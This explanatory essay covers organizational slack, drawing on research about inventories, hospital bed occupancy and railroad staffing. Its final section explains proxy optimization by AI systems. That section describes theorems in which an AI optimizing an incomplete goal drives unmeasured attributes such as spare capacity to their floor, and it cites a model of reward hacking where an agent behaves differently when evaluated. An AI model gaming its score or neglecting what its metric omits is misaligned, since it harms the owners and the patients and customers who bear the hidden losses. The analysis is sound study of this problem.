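Organizations may need some slack but not too much. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) proposed that innovation rises with slack up to a point and then falls, forming an inverted U. They reasoned that too little slack prevents people from trying anything uncertain, while too much makes managers lax about which projects they start and slow to stop the bad ones. Data from 264 departments of two multinational companies fitted this pattern. Their follow-up article, *What is the optimum amount of organizational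 slack?* (1997), argued that managers should look for the best amount of slack instead of asking whether it is good or bad.

The idea is popular throughout management research. Pierce and Aguinis (2012), in *The Too Much of a Good Thing Effect in Management*, propose that usually beneficial things become wasteful or harmful to an organization past some point. This is probably true of slack at some extreme, since a firm with a thousand idle employees for every busy one could not survive. A manager needs to know whether the firm is anywhere near that point.

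Researchers usually test for a turning point by fitting a curve:

performance = a + b × slack + c × slack²

If c is negative, the curve is an arch that peaks at slack = −b / (2c). Many studies have reported an inverted U because c was clearly negative, without checking where the peak was. Argilés-Bosch and colleagues did check. For overhead and return on assets, they found that b was −0.346 and c was −0.0315, which puts the peak about 5.5 standard deviations below the industry average. No firm in the sample had so little overhead, so over the range where firms operate, more overhead was associated with lower profits.

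Ten of the eleven apparent turning points failed this kind of check. The exception was equity relative to debt. Return on assets peaked when that ratio was about 0.9 standard deviations above average, and a tenth of the observations were beyond the peak.

They also reexamined *Organizational slack* (Chiu and Liaw, 2009), which reported two turning points among 529 Taiwanese technology firms. Profitability peaked where current assets were 16.6 times current liabilities, a ratio that fewer than 1% of the US observations reached. It hit a low point where overhead was 5.25 times sales, and no US firm in the data survived with overhead close to that level.

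This criticism concerns profits and growth, so it doesn't refute Nohria and Gulati's finding about innovation. But that finding comes from only two companies, which is weak evidence for a rule about all organizations.

A firm can also have a best amount of slack that comparisons between firms don't show. The elevator-motor supplier's best buffer was 26 because its demand was uncertain and its shortages were expensive. Another supplier with steadier demand might need only 10. If both hold the right amount, comparing their profits mostly shows how their markets differ and gives little indication of what would happen if either changed its buffer. I think Argilés-Bosch and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the right level of slack is not an optimization problem.

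### Evidence from the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test because firms had built up their reserves before anyone knew it was coming. Fahlenbrach, Rageth and Stulz (2021), in *How Valuable is Financial Flexibility when Revenue Stops?*, compared firms within the same industry. Share prices of firms with high financial flexibility fell 9.7 percentage points, or 26%, less than those of firms with low flexibility, which implies drops of roughly 28% and 37%. The gap remained as prices recovered, and cash helped most at the firms most exposed to the shock.

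*Exploring the role of organizational slack in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) examined the performance of US manufacturers over 12 quarters and similarly found that the pandemic did less harm to firms with more slack.

These results are evidence against judging reserves only by profits in ordinary years, but they don't show that every firm should have held more cash. If a shock of that size comes once in 50 years, avoiding a loss of 9.7% is worth about 0.2% of the share price a year, plus whatever the reserve is worth in smaller shocks. A firm whose managers waste more than that would be better off without the reserve. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also found no evidence that recent payouts to shareholders had made things worse, which gives Jensen's side some support. Flexible firms may also have had better managers, who would have coped better anyway.

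### Has AI adoption changed how much slack firms have?

There is little direct evidence so far. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) tracked the use of AI to carry out tasks in business processes, which grew from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025. It found no significant link between adoption and either revenue per employee or capital spending. If adopters had cut many spare staff without losing sales, revenue per employee should have risen, so the result gives no sign of such cuts. But adoption is still so low that these cuts could easily go undetected, and the paper makes no causal claims.

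Slack could also affect AI adoption. *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026) proposes that firms under strong competitive pressure spend their slack on experiments with AI. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) raises the possibility that signs of AI adoption reflect a firm's general approach to managing risk. A careful firm might adopt AI and keep large reserves without either affecting the other.

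AI may create slack as well as remove it, since a tool that halves the time a task takes leaves someone with free hours. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) points out that such savings lead to innovation only when the firm uses them to develop something it couldn't offer before. A study that recorded only the number of employees would miss this.

### What the accounts leave out

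Researchers have measured slack in many ways, including empty theater seats and unoccupied hospital beds, but most large studies use ratios from company accounts. These ratios are easy to collect and let researchers compare thousands of firms, though they are a poor guide to what an organization could do in an emergency.

The hospital group's accounts don't show whether its elevator technicians can also repair boilers, whether a supplier likes the group enough to rush it a part, or whether the head of maintenance has a free afternoon to read fault reports. Leibenstein wrote that people normally have a great deal of "intellectual slack", which is much harder to observe than an idle machine. Overhead ratios can also count busy people as slack, because a large and effective sales force raises a firm's overhead. Malen criticizes these ratios because they don't separate spare people from spare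 equipment.

Even with perfect measures, it would be hard to tell whether slack causes better performance. Successful firms can afford more slack, which makes slack look more helpful than it is. But firms with unpredictable customers also need more slack, and they may earn less because of those customers, so slack can look harmful. Because these errors push in opposite directions, nobody can correct for them by simply raising or lowering the estimates.

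This matters for any manager who wants to learn the right amount of slack from past data, and perhaps more for an AI manager that acts on its estimates automatically. A system trained on the US industrial data to raise next year's return on assets would learn to cut stock, equipment and overhead. If it were trained on the same firms to raise sales growth, it would learn to add all three. Neither version would have data on what happens to a firm that goes below the observed levels, or to one that fails.

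An organization can learn more by deliberately changing its own slack. A hospital group with 20 similar repair teams could choose ten at random, cut each from five technicians to four, and compare them with the other ten after a year. That would give a fair estimate of the extra waiting and the money saved. But a one-year trial would probably not include a rare emergency such as a flood. It might also be too short to show the effect on innovation. A technician who used the spare hours to design a better door mechanism might need three years to finish it, and by then the group would have cut the other ten teams too.

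## What happened to organizations that ran with thin buffers?

A hospital group that cut ten of its repair teams for a year would probably not see a flood during that year. Manufacturers, hospitals and railroads have run with thin buffers for much longer, and many have faced a shock in that time. People made these cuts, but an AI manager with the same target could make the same ones.

### Manufacturers with little stock

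Under just-in-time production, a factory orders materials often and in small amounts, so they arrive shortly before it needs them. In surveys from 2007 and 2015, about 70% of manufacturers reported using lean methods of this kind. American businesses now hold about 20% less stock relative to their sales than they did in 1970.

In *Spread Too Thin*, Ortiz (2023) searched news reports and company filings for phrases such as "zero inventory" to find when about 185 US manufacturers adopted just-in-time production. The full sample covered about 2,500 firms from 1971 to 2019. After a firm adopted the method, its inventory fell by about 13% relative to sales, its sales rose by 9% and its sales per worker rose by 7.5%. Adopters also grew more steadily than other firms in their industry, with swings about 17% smaller in sales growth and about 23% smaller in employment growth.

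Ortiz presents these as correlations, since productive firms may be more likely to adopt the method. The figures on steadiness are probably the weakest, because they compare adopters with other firms instead of comparing each firm with its own past. A factory whose orders were always steady can more easily run on little stock.

The same firms did worse when supplies were short. Ortiz measured shortages by the ratio of unfilled orders to new orders across the economy, which rises when manufacturers can't keep up. When that ratio rose by 10%, sales fell by about 1.6% at firms without just-in-time production and by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more at firms with it. Their sales were therefore 30% to 50% more sensitive to bottlenecks.

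Adopters probably also suffered more from bad weather at their suppliers, though it is hard to say how much. When a storm or similar event hit the area around a supplier's headquarters, adopters lost 8.6% more in sales and 6.6% more in employment than the supplier's other customers. That comparison covered only 172 firms. A looser one, with 349 firms, found gaps of 2.5% and 1.4%, too small to distinguish from chance. The estimates may be too low, because a storm at a supplier's headquarters can miss its factories.

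Ortiz modeled a whole economy running on small inventories, because comparisons between firms can't show what happens at that scale. In the model, every order carries a fixed cost, whatever its size. A firm can pay to set up a just-in-time system that makes ordering cheaper, and it then orders more often and keeps less in stock. Ortiz fitted one version of the model to data from 1990 to 2019 and another to data from 1971 to 1989, when the method was new to the United States. In normal times, profits are 8.8% higher and output is 7.8% higher in the modern version than in the earlier one.

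Ortiz then made ordering suddenly more expensive in both versions. Firms with plenty of stock could wait to order, but many with little stock also put off their orders and ran short of materials. Ortiz set the size of the shock so that output in the modern economy fell by 2.2%, as US output did in 2020. Output in the older economy fell by 1.7 percentage points less. Over the whole recovery, the modern economy lost more than twice as much output as the older one.

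By these figures, the lean economy still produces about 6% more than the older one even in the worst year. Households gain much less, about as much as they would from 0.38% more consumption. In the model, the gain comes from cheaper ordering, which also leads to thin stocks. An AI manager that cut stock without making orders cheaper or deliveries faster would probably take on the extra risk for little of the gain.

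The model's estimates also depend a lot on how Ortiz set it up. An earlier version of the paper (Ortiz, 2022) compared the modern economy with one that had no just-in-time production. Firms in the modern economy were worth 1.3% more, but an unexpected shock caused a contraction about 15% deeper, far less than the doubling in the later version. Both versions show a tradeoff between firm value and vulnerability to shocks, but its size remains uncertain.

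### Hospitals that run nearly full

In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) studied 82,280 patients with one of six dangerous conditions, such as stroke, pneumonia or heart attack, in 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. For each of a patient's first seven days, the researchers looked up the highest occupancy the patient's department had reached since admission. Occupancy of up to 92.5% had no detectable effect on the risk of death, but above that level the risk rose steeply.

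About 17% of the patients experienced occupancy above that threshold, and 541 of them died. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that 78 of the 541, or one in seven, would have survived if occupancy had never passed the threshold. Those 78 deaths were one in 55 of all deaths in the sample.

Crowding can look deadlier than it is because doctors in a full ward send healthier patients home early, and those who stay are sicker on average. Kuntz and colleagues corrected for this in two ways and got almost the same threshold each time. Their estimate still has a wide margin, from 88.9% to 96.0%, and they had no data on daily staffing levels.

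The 92.5% threshold is also easy to misread. The researchers had no reliable count of staffed beds, so they defined 100% as the largest number of patients a department had on any night. A department that never used its last ten beds would still have more than ten free when it passed 92.5%. Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani (2022) report in *The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality* that English health officials have recommended keeping occupancy below 92%. English occupancy is a share of the available beds, however, so the similarity between the two numbers is a coincidence.

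A threshold like this could mislead any manager who raises occupancy gradually, because going from 75% to 85%, and then to 90%, would appear to do no harm. Fitting a straight line to past data wouldn't help much. When Kuntz and colleagues tried it, the slope was only about a fourteenth of the one they found above the threshold.

### How a ward's buffers run out

Kuntz and colleagues attribute the threshold to the number of buffers a hospital has. Hospitals usually plan for average occupancy of 85% to 90%, which leaves some beds free for busy days. When those fill up, managers can ask for overtime, borrow staff from other departments, hire temporary nurses or cancel planned operations. UK hospitals spent 9.4% of their nursing budgets on temporary staff in 2004–05. Doctors and nurses also work harder and longer in a crisis and prioritize the sickest patients.

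A hospital draws on all of these buffers at once, but they run out at different times. Eventually every bed is taken and new patients have to stay in other departments. There are no more planned operations to cancel, and the agencies have nobody qualified to send. The hospital can't turn emergency patients away, so the quality of care falls. Staff begin to cut corners even with seriously ill patients. Stress also impairs their memory and attention, and they make more mistakes.

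If this explanation is right, the 92.5% threshold isn't a fixed property of wards. A hospital that cut its overtime budget and ended its agency contracts would see no difference on most days, but its threshold would presumably be lower. An AI manager that tracked only beds couldn't detect that change.

Discharging patients early is another buffer. *The implications of high bed occupancy rates on readmission rates in England* (2019), which covers 136 hospital organizations between 2014 and 2016, links a 1% increase in occupancy to a 0.49% increase in the rate of discharge. *Does Hospital Crowding Matter?* (Hoe, 2022) uses surges in emergency admissions to English trauma and orthopedic departments. These surges were close to random, so the study is better evidence of cause than most. A fairly large surge (one standard deviation) raised unplanned readmissions by 4.1%, apparently because patients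 left "quicker and sicker". The effect was larger in departments with fewer beds. A hospital that tracked only occupancy and deaths would miss this harm, because it appears after patients go home.

### Do small hospitals reach the limit earlier?

*The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality* (Sharma, Moffa and colleagues, 2022) covers 1.15 million stays in 102 Swiss hospitals. Each extra day that a patient spent in a hospital above its limit raised the odds of dying within 14 days by 2%. About 1.5% of all patients died in that time, so each day of crowding meant roughly three more deaths per 10,000 patients. The German estimate is about 54 deaths per 10,000 patients who experienced crowding, but those patients were already much sicker.

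The limits ranged from 42.1% to 95.9% of a hospital's busiest day. They were all above 92% at university hospitals and lowest at small local ones. Niggli's *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*, the university's own account, explains that small hospitals have larger swings in occupancy while the number of doctors and nurses stays about the same. Three of the small hospitals had fewer than ten patients on an average day, according to *Variation of Daily Care Demand in Swiss General Hospitals*. Two unexpected admissions there would add more than 20% to the workload.

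However, this result follows partly from the method. Sharma and colleagues set each hospital's limit at the occupancy it exceeded on the busiest 15% of its days, so a hospital that is usually quiet gets a low limit whether or not its patients are in more danger at 42% occupancy. They tried other cutoffs and found that this one fitted best, but they did not estimate a separate danger point for each hospital. It is safer to conclude that patients are at slightly more risk on days that are unusually busy for their own hospital. This agrees with Green's finding that small maternity units need a larger share of empty beds.

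Other studies disagree about whether full hospitals are dangerous. Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani compared English hospitals between 2010 and 2018. Where average occupancy was 5 percentage points higher, overall mortality was 1.1% higher and mortality after surgery was 3.1% higher. But they found no link with deaths from heart attacks, strokes or hip fractures, three of the six conditions in the German study. Most of the links they did find came from lasting differences between hospitals, so hospitals that are always full may have other problems that raise mortality.

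Yearly averages could explain some of the conflict. A hospital that is 88% full every day and one that swings between 78% and 98% can have the same average, but only the second goes past a threshold of 92.5%. The English figures can't distinguish between these hospitals, so they can't rule out harm on the fullest days.

### What it would cost to keep a reserve

Kuntz and colleagues also estimated that adding 1% to the capacity of every department in their sample would cost €30.4 million a year and save about 22 lives, or €1.37 million for each life. If the hospitals added the beds and equipment but brought in extra doctors and nurses only when occupancy passed the threshold, the same reduction in deaths would cost €17.4 million, or €0.79 million for each life. Both estimates count only deaths among patients with the six conditions, so the benefit of either option is probably larger.

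The saving is so large because departments were above the threshold on only 4% of days. But the calculation assumes that qualified staff are available on exactly those days and cost nothing on the others. Someone has to employ those nurses for the rest of the year or pay them to be on call. If an agency does this, it holds the reserve instead of the hospital, and if it also cut its idle staff, every hospital it serves would be short on the same busy day.

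Sharing existing capacity could help without adding any. Kuntz and colleagues grouped hospitals less than 30 kilometers apart into clusters and estimated that sharing beds within each cluster would have avoided 27 of the 78 deaths due to high occupancy. The estimate comes from a calculation rather than a trial, and it leaves out the cost and delay of moving patients. Competing hospitals may also not want to cooperate. Michael Simon, who led the Basel study, also recommends pooling capacity.

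### Railroads that cut crews to lower one ratio

Railroads report an operating ratio, their operating costs divided by their revenue, and investors watch it closely. A railroad with revenue of $10 billion and operating costs of $6.5 billion has a ratio of 65%. If it cuts reserve crews and locomotives that cost $200 million a year and carries the same freight, the ratio drops to 63%.

Six of the seven largest US freight railroads adopted a strategy called precision scheduled railroading. It has no agreed definition, but the people interviewed for *Freight Rail* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), associated it with fewer staff, longer trains and fewer locomotives. The seven railroads together cut their staff by about 28% between 2011 and 2021. In a letter asking for the report, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2021) wrote that railroads had cut costs "in pursuit of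 lower operating ratios for short-term revenue gains".

Some of those jobs would have been waste, since longer trains need fewer crews to move the same freight. But by early 2022 trains were standing still for lack of crews. A member of the Surface Transportation Board, the federal freight rail regulator, later told the Senate Commerce Committee that one animal feed company had to spend $3 million on other transport to keep animals fed. Another had to stop selling feed because a loaded train waited a week for a crew.

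The Surface Transportation Board directed executives of BNSF, CSX, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific to appear at a two-day hearing it held in April 2022 (*STB Issues Hearing Notice for Urgent Issues in Freight Rail Service*, 2022). In a statement quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2022), the Board's chair, Martin Oberman, put the job losses at 29%, or about 45,000 people. Oberman said the cuts had "directly contributed" to the poor service because the railroads were short of employees on too many parts of their networks.

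The railroads disputed that their strategy was to blame. They describe it as necessary for "efficiency and reliability", according to Grainnet's *USDA Grain Transportation Report (1/12)*. At the hearing, James Foote, the head of CSX, told the Board that the company's lower costs were not artificial and that it was still spending heavily on rail, ties and ballast (Sneider). After the hearing, the Association of American Railroads (2022) said its members acknowledged the service problems and were hiring.

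The pandemic was clearly part of the cause. Railroads furloughed workers when demand fell, and others were ill or in quarantine when demand returned. Oberman accepted this in an earlier letter that the SMART Union quotes, but worried that years of job cuts had made the problem worse. BNSF, the one large railroad that hadn't adopted the strategy, was also among the four that the Board called in, which counts in the strategy's favor. But the 28% cut in staff covers all seven railroads, so a railroad could have lost its reserve crews without formally adopting the strategy.

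Most of the people GAO interviewed thought the cuts may have made the rail network less resilient to events such as extreme weather and the pandemic, and one railroad agreed that a shortage of crews and locomotives had slowed its recovery from disruptions, according to Trains' *Federal report sheds little light on impact of Precision Scheduled Railroading*. These are informed opinions, and GAO did not settle the question. It also found the effect on safety inconclusive, according to Progressive Railroading's *PSR's impact on rail safety 'inconclusive,' GAO says* (2022).

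Railroad managers pursued one ratio too far without AI. Customers complained, a regulator summoned the executives, and the executives had to explain the ratio in public and start hiring. This check may be missing when software makes the cuts. Even for the railroads, it took years to work, and by then the experienced crews had gone.

### Buffers that organizations kept on purpose

Austrian law requires intensive care units to employ at least two nurses per bed to cover all shifts, and at least three in the most advanced units. Austria also has more intensive care beds per person than most of Europe. Zajic, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes*, studied 415,584 admissions to 144 of these units between 2013 and 2022. When a unit had more patients than planned beds, the risk of death was about 6% higher than in a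 unit 76% to 100% full, a difference that could easily be chance. In units less than three-quarters full, the risk was 9% to 10% higher, perhaps because staff there got less practice.

This is consistent with nurses, not beds, being the buffer that mattered. But the study can't prove it, because it didn't compare these units with units that were not subject to the staffing rules. Its range of uncertainty also includes a risk up to 15% higher in overfull units.

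The Austrian reserve also had limits. During the pandemic, between 2020 and 2022, the risk of death was 18% higher in overfull units. In England, COVID patients admitted to intensive care when over 85% of the beds with ventilators were in use had 23% higher odds of dying than those admitted at 45% to 85%, according to *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk*. For a 70-year-old man with no other illnesses, being admitted at over 85% instead of under 45% added as much risk as being more than ten years older. Patients may have been sicker at the peaks of the pandemic in ways the records don't show, so crowding may not explain the whole difference.

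Manufacturers have rebuilt buffers too. *Death to inventories! (Long live inventories.)* (Horwich, 2022) describes how American inventories fell through the 1990s and began to rise around 2004 in nearly every industry. The economist Maria Jose Carreras Valle traces much of the rise to imports from China, which were cheap but took about 30 days to arrive by sea and often came late. Firms that relied more on imported parts kept more stock. In Carreras Valle's model, better technology and Chinese imports together explain 61% of the earlier fall and 34% of the rise.

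Managers who had learned to treat stock as waste added it back when deliveries became slower and less certain. This follows the square-root rule for safety stock, and ordinary inventory software would make the same correction if someone gave it the new delivery times. But firms see late ships in their records every month and rarely see a pandemic. Carreras Valle says that firms did not insure against the worst case because it would have been "incredibly costly", and many of them ran out of goods in 2020 and 2021.

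Firms sometimes respond to a threat by becoming leaner. *An Examination of the Tariff-Induced "Tug of War"* (Paraskevas, Wiedmer and Craighead, 2025) compared firms in industries affected by the 2018 US tariffs with firms in other industries, and found that the affected firms became leaner. One possible reason is that tariffs make imported parts more expensive to stock, even as they make a buffer more useful.

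### Who gains and who loses

A thin buffer saves money every week, and the savings appear in the accounts. The losses are rare and can be hard to see even when they happen. In the German hospitals, 78 of the 4,247 deaths were due to crowding, but no doctor could have said which ones. The effect could be detected only by comparing tens of thousands of patients, which a single hospital could not have done from its own records.

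Organizations bear some of the losses themselves, but their customers and patients bear others. Just-in-time manufacturers lost sales when their suppliers were in trouble, and the railroads had to hire again. The feed company, however, paid the $3 million for other transport, and the patients who went home too early got sick again. An operating ratio or a cost per patient doesn't include losses to customers or patients unless the organization has to pay compensation or loses business.

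This can lead an organization to hold too little slack even if it knows the risks exactly. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a flood that damages the hospital group's elevators, and the fifth technician would prevent $3 million of harm if it happened. The technician is worth $150,000 a year on average and costs $104,000, so the job is worth keeping. But if half of the harm would fall on patients the group never compensates, the technician is worth only $75,000 a year to the group. A manager who counted only the group's own money would cut the job, and so would an AI manager with the same instructions.

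## Why would an optimizer treat slack as waste?

The hospital group cut its fifth technician because its calculation left out the patients' half of the benefit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies the general case, in which a machine's goal covers only some of the things its owner cares about. It proves that a machine that fully optimizes such a goal drives the other things as low as they can go, and that under certain conditions the owner's losses have no limit.

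### A goal with something missing

The model describes the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the owner cares about. More of any attribute is better, and a function U of all L attributes gives the total value to the owner.

The attributes draw on shared resources such as money, so they can't all increase without limit. In the model, this constraint is C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the list of attributes and C rises whenever any of them rises. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

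The owner can't write down everything that matters, so they give the machine a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as the limits allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the site's value to them is the sum of the four. A shared limit keeps the sum of the four squares at or below 100. The best choice is 5 for each, which gives a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and none of the four can go below zero, the machine raises those two to about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero, for a total of about 14.

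The smaller repair team, which gets 8 jobs a day, fits the same model. Suppose the hospital group pays $100 a day for each job the team has the capacity to do daily. The group wants both spare repair capacity and money left for other uses, and its budget limits both. The cost per job is a proxy that covers only the money.

### Why spare capacity falls to its floor

If the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state (Theorem 1).

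Suppose the machine has settled on a state in which an attribute missing from the proxy is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly doesn't change the proxy, but it frees some of the shared resource. The machine can use that resource to raise an attribute that the proxy does include, which raises the proxy. The original state therefore wasn't the best one available, and the machine could not have settled there.

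For the repair team, the attribute missing from the score is spare capacity. Each cut of a tenth of a job a day saves $10, so the software keeps cutting until no spare capacity is left. The proof holds whether or not that capacity is useful. Software with this goal removes slack because slack costs money and adds nothing to the score.

The theorem applies to both ordinary planning software and learned policies, provided they fully optimize the proxy, because it doesn't depend on how the machine optimizes. It also requires a tradeoff. If the technicians have contracts until the end of the year, cutting their hours saves nothing, so the software wouldn't improve its result by cutting them.

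Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the result of Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal". For example, the right minimum number of technicians is zero if they can't repair the elevators that break down.

### When the harm has no limit

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimizing the proxy does serious harm. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. Mathematically, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have at least a given value must be compact, which means closed and bounded. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to ensure this. Returns diminish when another unit of resource adds less value the more of an attribute there is, with the added value shrinking toward zero.

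The second condition is that some missing attribute has a low enough floor. If both conditions hold, then for any level of value, some floor is low enough to leave the owner at or below that level.

Hospitals care about spare repair capacity because it keeps elevators working. Spare capacity can't fall below zero, but the number of elevators out of order grows without limit as it approaches zero. By the formula for the repair team, an average of 4 elevators are out of order when the team has spare capacity for 2 jobs a day, 80 when it has a tenth of a job, and 8,000 when it has a thousandth. No hospital group has 8,000 elevators, so the real harm has a limit. It can still be far larger than the saving, since cutting the last tenth of a job saves only $10 a day.

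A legal minimum can raise the floor. Austria's staffing law for intensive care, for example, applies whatever a hospital's software recommends.

### What happens when waiting has a price

Most inventory and staffing software doesn't ignore shortages completely, because someone enters a price for them.

Suppose each elevator that is waiting for repair or under repair truly costs the hospitals $50 a day. If the team has spare capacity of s jobs a day, an average of 8/s elevators are out of order, so

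daily cost = 100 × (8 + s) + 50 × 8/s

The first part is the cost of capacity and the second is the cost of waiting. A little more spare capacity is worth buying as long as it reduces the cost of waiting by more than it adds to the cost of capacity. The two effects balance at

s = √(50 × 8/100) = 2

If the group enters a price of $12.50 instead of $50, the same formula gives √(12.50 × 8/100) = 1. The table shows the daily cost the software would calculate at each price for several levels of spare capacity.

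| Spare capacity (jobs a day) | Waiting priced at $0 | Waiting priced at $12.50 | Waiting priced at $50 (true cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1,200 | $1,225 | $1,300 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $1,050 | $1,200 |
| 1 | $900 | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| 0.5 | $850 | $1,050 | $1,650 |
| 0.1 | $810 | $1,810 | $4,810 |

At a price of $12.50, the software cuts spare capacity from 2 to 1 and reports a saving of $50 a day, but the true cost rises by $100. At a price of zero, every cut looks like an improvement, so the software removes all the spare capacity. It would also cut the capacity for ordinary work unless another rule prevented that.

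The same arithmetic shows that a price protects the buffer. With the correct price, the software keeps 2 jobs a day of spare capacity without anyone telling it that slack is useful. The buffer varies with the square root of the price, so a price at a quarter of the correct level only halves the buffer and raises the true cost by about 8%. Larger errors are much worse. A price of $0.50 leaves spare capacity of 0.2 jobs a day and an average of 40 elevators out of order, and the true cost more than doubles to $2,820.

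The price can also be too high. At $200, the software would keep spare capacity of 4, which also costs the group $100 a day more than it should. Cutting from 4 to 2 would save that $100, but cutting further to 1 would raise true costs by $100 a day. Software that ignores waiting would report a saving from both cuts, so a good result from the first is weak evidence for making the second.

Some AI managers may give weight to things their score leaves out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that partly follows its score and partly follows its owner's real aims. The agent puts too little effort into whatever the score omits, but not necessarily none. Suppose the score covers only money, and the agent gives it three-quarters of the weight and the owner's aims a quarter. The agent would act as if waiting cost $12.50 instead of $50, and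 so keep spare capacity of 1. The three-quarters weight is invented for this example. In practice, someone would have to estimate it by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation.

### Why the price is often too low

An optimizer can read the cost of capacity from the payroll, but it has to estimate the cost of waiting, and several common problems make that estimate too low.

Rare events may be missing from the data. Suppose a broken elevator usually costs the hospitals $12.50 a day, but one breakdown in 40 affects an elevator that serves an operating theater and costs $1,500 a day. The average is then about $50 a day. A record of 40 breakdowns has a 36% chance of including none of the expensive ones, and software that used such a record would set the price at $12.50.

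A manager may review a capacity cut before its full effect appears. If the group cuts capacity to 8.1 jobs a day, the long-run average is 80 elevators out of order, but a queue this long takes years to build up. Starting with no backlog, the average would be roughly 16 after a month, 26 after three months and 45 after a year. At three months, the manager would see the full saving but only about a third of the eventual queue.

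People with short-term targets sometimes knowingly accept a loss. Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value* describes a survey from the mid-2000s in which 55% of firms would delay a project to avoid missing an earnings target, even if the delay sacrificed value. Firms also reported putting off maintenance and hiring. An AI manager with a quarterly target would have the same incentive.

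Finally, other people may bear the losses, as in the case of the fifth technician. If each broken elevator costs the hospital group $12.50 a day and costs patients $37.50, more data would not correct the price, because the group would be pricing its own losses accurately.

### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

Even with the right prices, software has to estimate how each plan would turn out. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the plan estimated to be best will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

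In the simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The winner's curse in bidding is similar, because the contractor with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost of the job.

The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more, because luck then has less influence on which one is chosen. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, rather than the 0.22 given in the original article.

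*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that an overoptimistic estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. If all three options are equally good, picking the one with the highest estimate does no harm. The curse is more dangerous when the software has much less information about some plans than others.

Suppose the hospital group knows exactly what its current staffing plan costs. Its software compares that plan with 20 leaner ones, each of which would actually cost $100 a day more. The software's cost estimates for the leaner plans have independent errors with a standard deviation of $100. Each leaner plan has a 16% chance of looking cheaper than the current one, but the chance that at least one does is 97%. On average, the plan with the lowest estimate appears to save about $87 a day, but adopting it would cost the group an extra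 $100 a day.

In practice, similar plans would probably share some errors, which lowers the risk, while comparing more plans raises it. The curse also applies to plans that add staff. Twenty untested plans to hire more technicians would produce the same illusion, but software set up to lower costs will mostly compare cuts.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) analyzes systems that learn from a fixed set of past records. Underestimating some good plans does little damage if the system rates at least one good plan about right, but a single large overestimate can determine the choice. If the repair team has never run with spare capacity below 1, its records can't correct an overoptimistic estimate of what would happen at 0.5.

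### Does the goal have to leave something out?

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) accepts Theorem 1 but argues that Theorem 2 doesn't explain when optimizing a proxy does harm, partly because the floor may limit the damage. In Neth's example, value is the sum of two features, x and y, under the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy includes only x, so optimizing it raises x to about 4.25 and reduces y to zero. Total value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both features started at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both started at 2.

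If x is money saved and y is spare capacity, the second case is an organization that managed its resources badly. It gains from a crude cost-cutter even though it loses all its slack. Leibenstein's inefficient factories might have been like this.

Theorem 2 also excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. Neth considers this exclusion unreasonable, since a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

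Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today. Together, Actual Balance and Theorem 1 imply that optimizing the proxy will eventually leave the owner worse off than before, but they don't establish how soon.

Actual Balance is easier to check than the conditions of Theorem 2. A manager can ask whether the organization would be worse off with none of a particular kind of slack, however well it spent the savings. The answer is almost certainly yes for spare beds in a maternity ward and probably no for managers' nice offices.

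Neth's other objection is that real proxies may include every attribute that matters but weight them wrongly, as the repair team's software does with its price of $12.50. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to that software, which keeps half of the best buffer.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues took up this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). They studied goals that rise with every attribute the owner cares about but trade them off at different rates, and found that such goals can still lead to very bad outcomes. An outcome is efficient if nobody can improve one attribute without giving up some of another. They proved that when the possible outcomes are bounded, for any efficient outcome, however little the owner values it, some goal of this kind leads to it.

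One example is an AI agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its score rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some weightings of the two, it still scores highest by serving as many meals as possible and giving up satisfaction entirely.

The repair team works the same way, because nobody can shorten the average queue without paying for more capacity. Every level of spare capacity is therefore efficient, and for each level there is a positive price of waiting at which the software would choose it. At $0.50, the software takes waiting into account and still leaves 40 elevators out of order.

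Cross and colleagues also show that an AI agent's goal can match its owners' values in most situations and still be dangerous. A small railroad junction with two switches has four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent could rank the other three as its owners do but prefer the crash to all of them. An AI manager's good decisions in ordinary weeks are therefore limited evidence of how it would decide during a flood.

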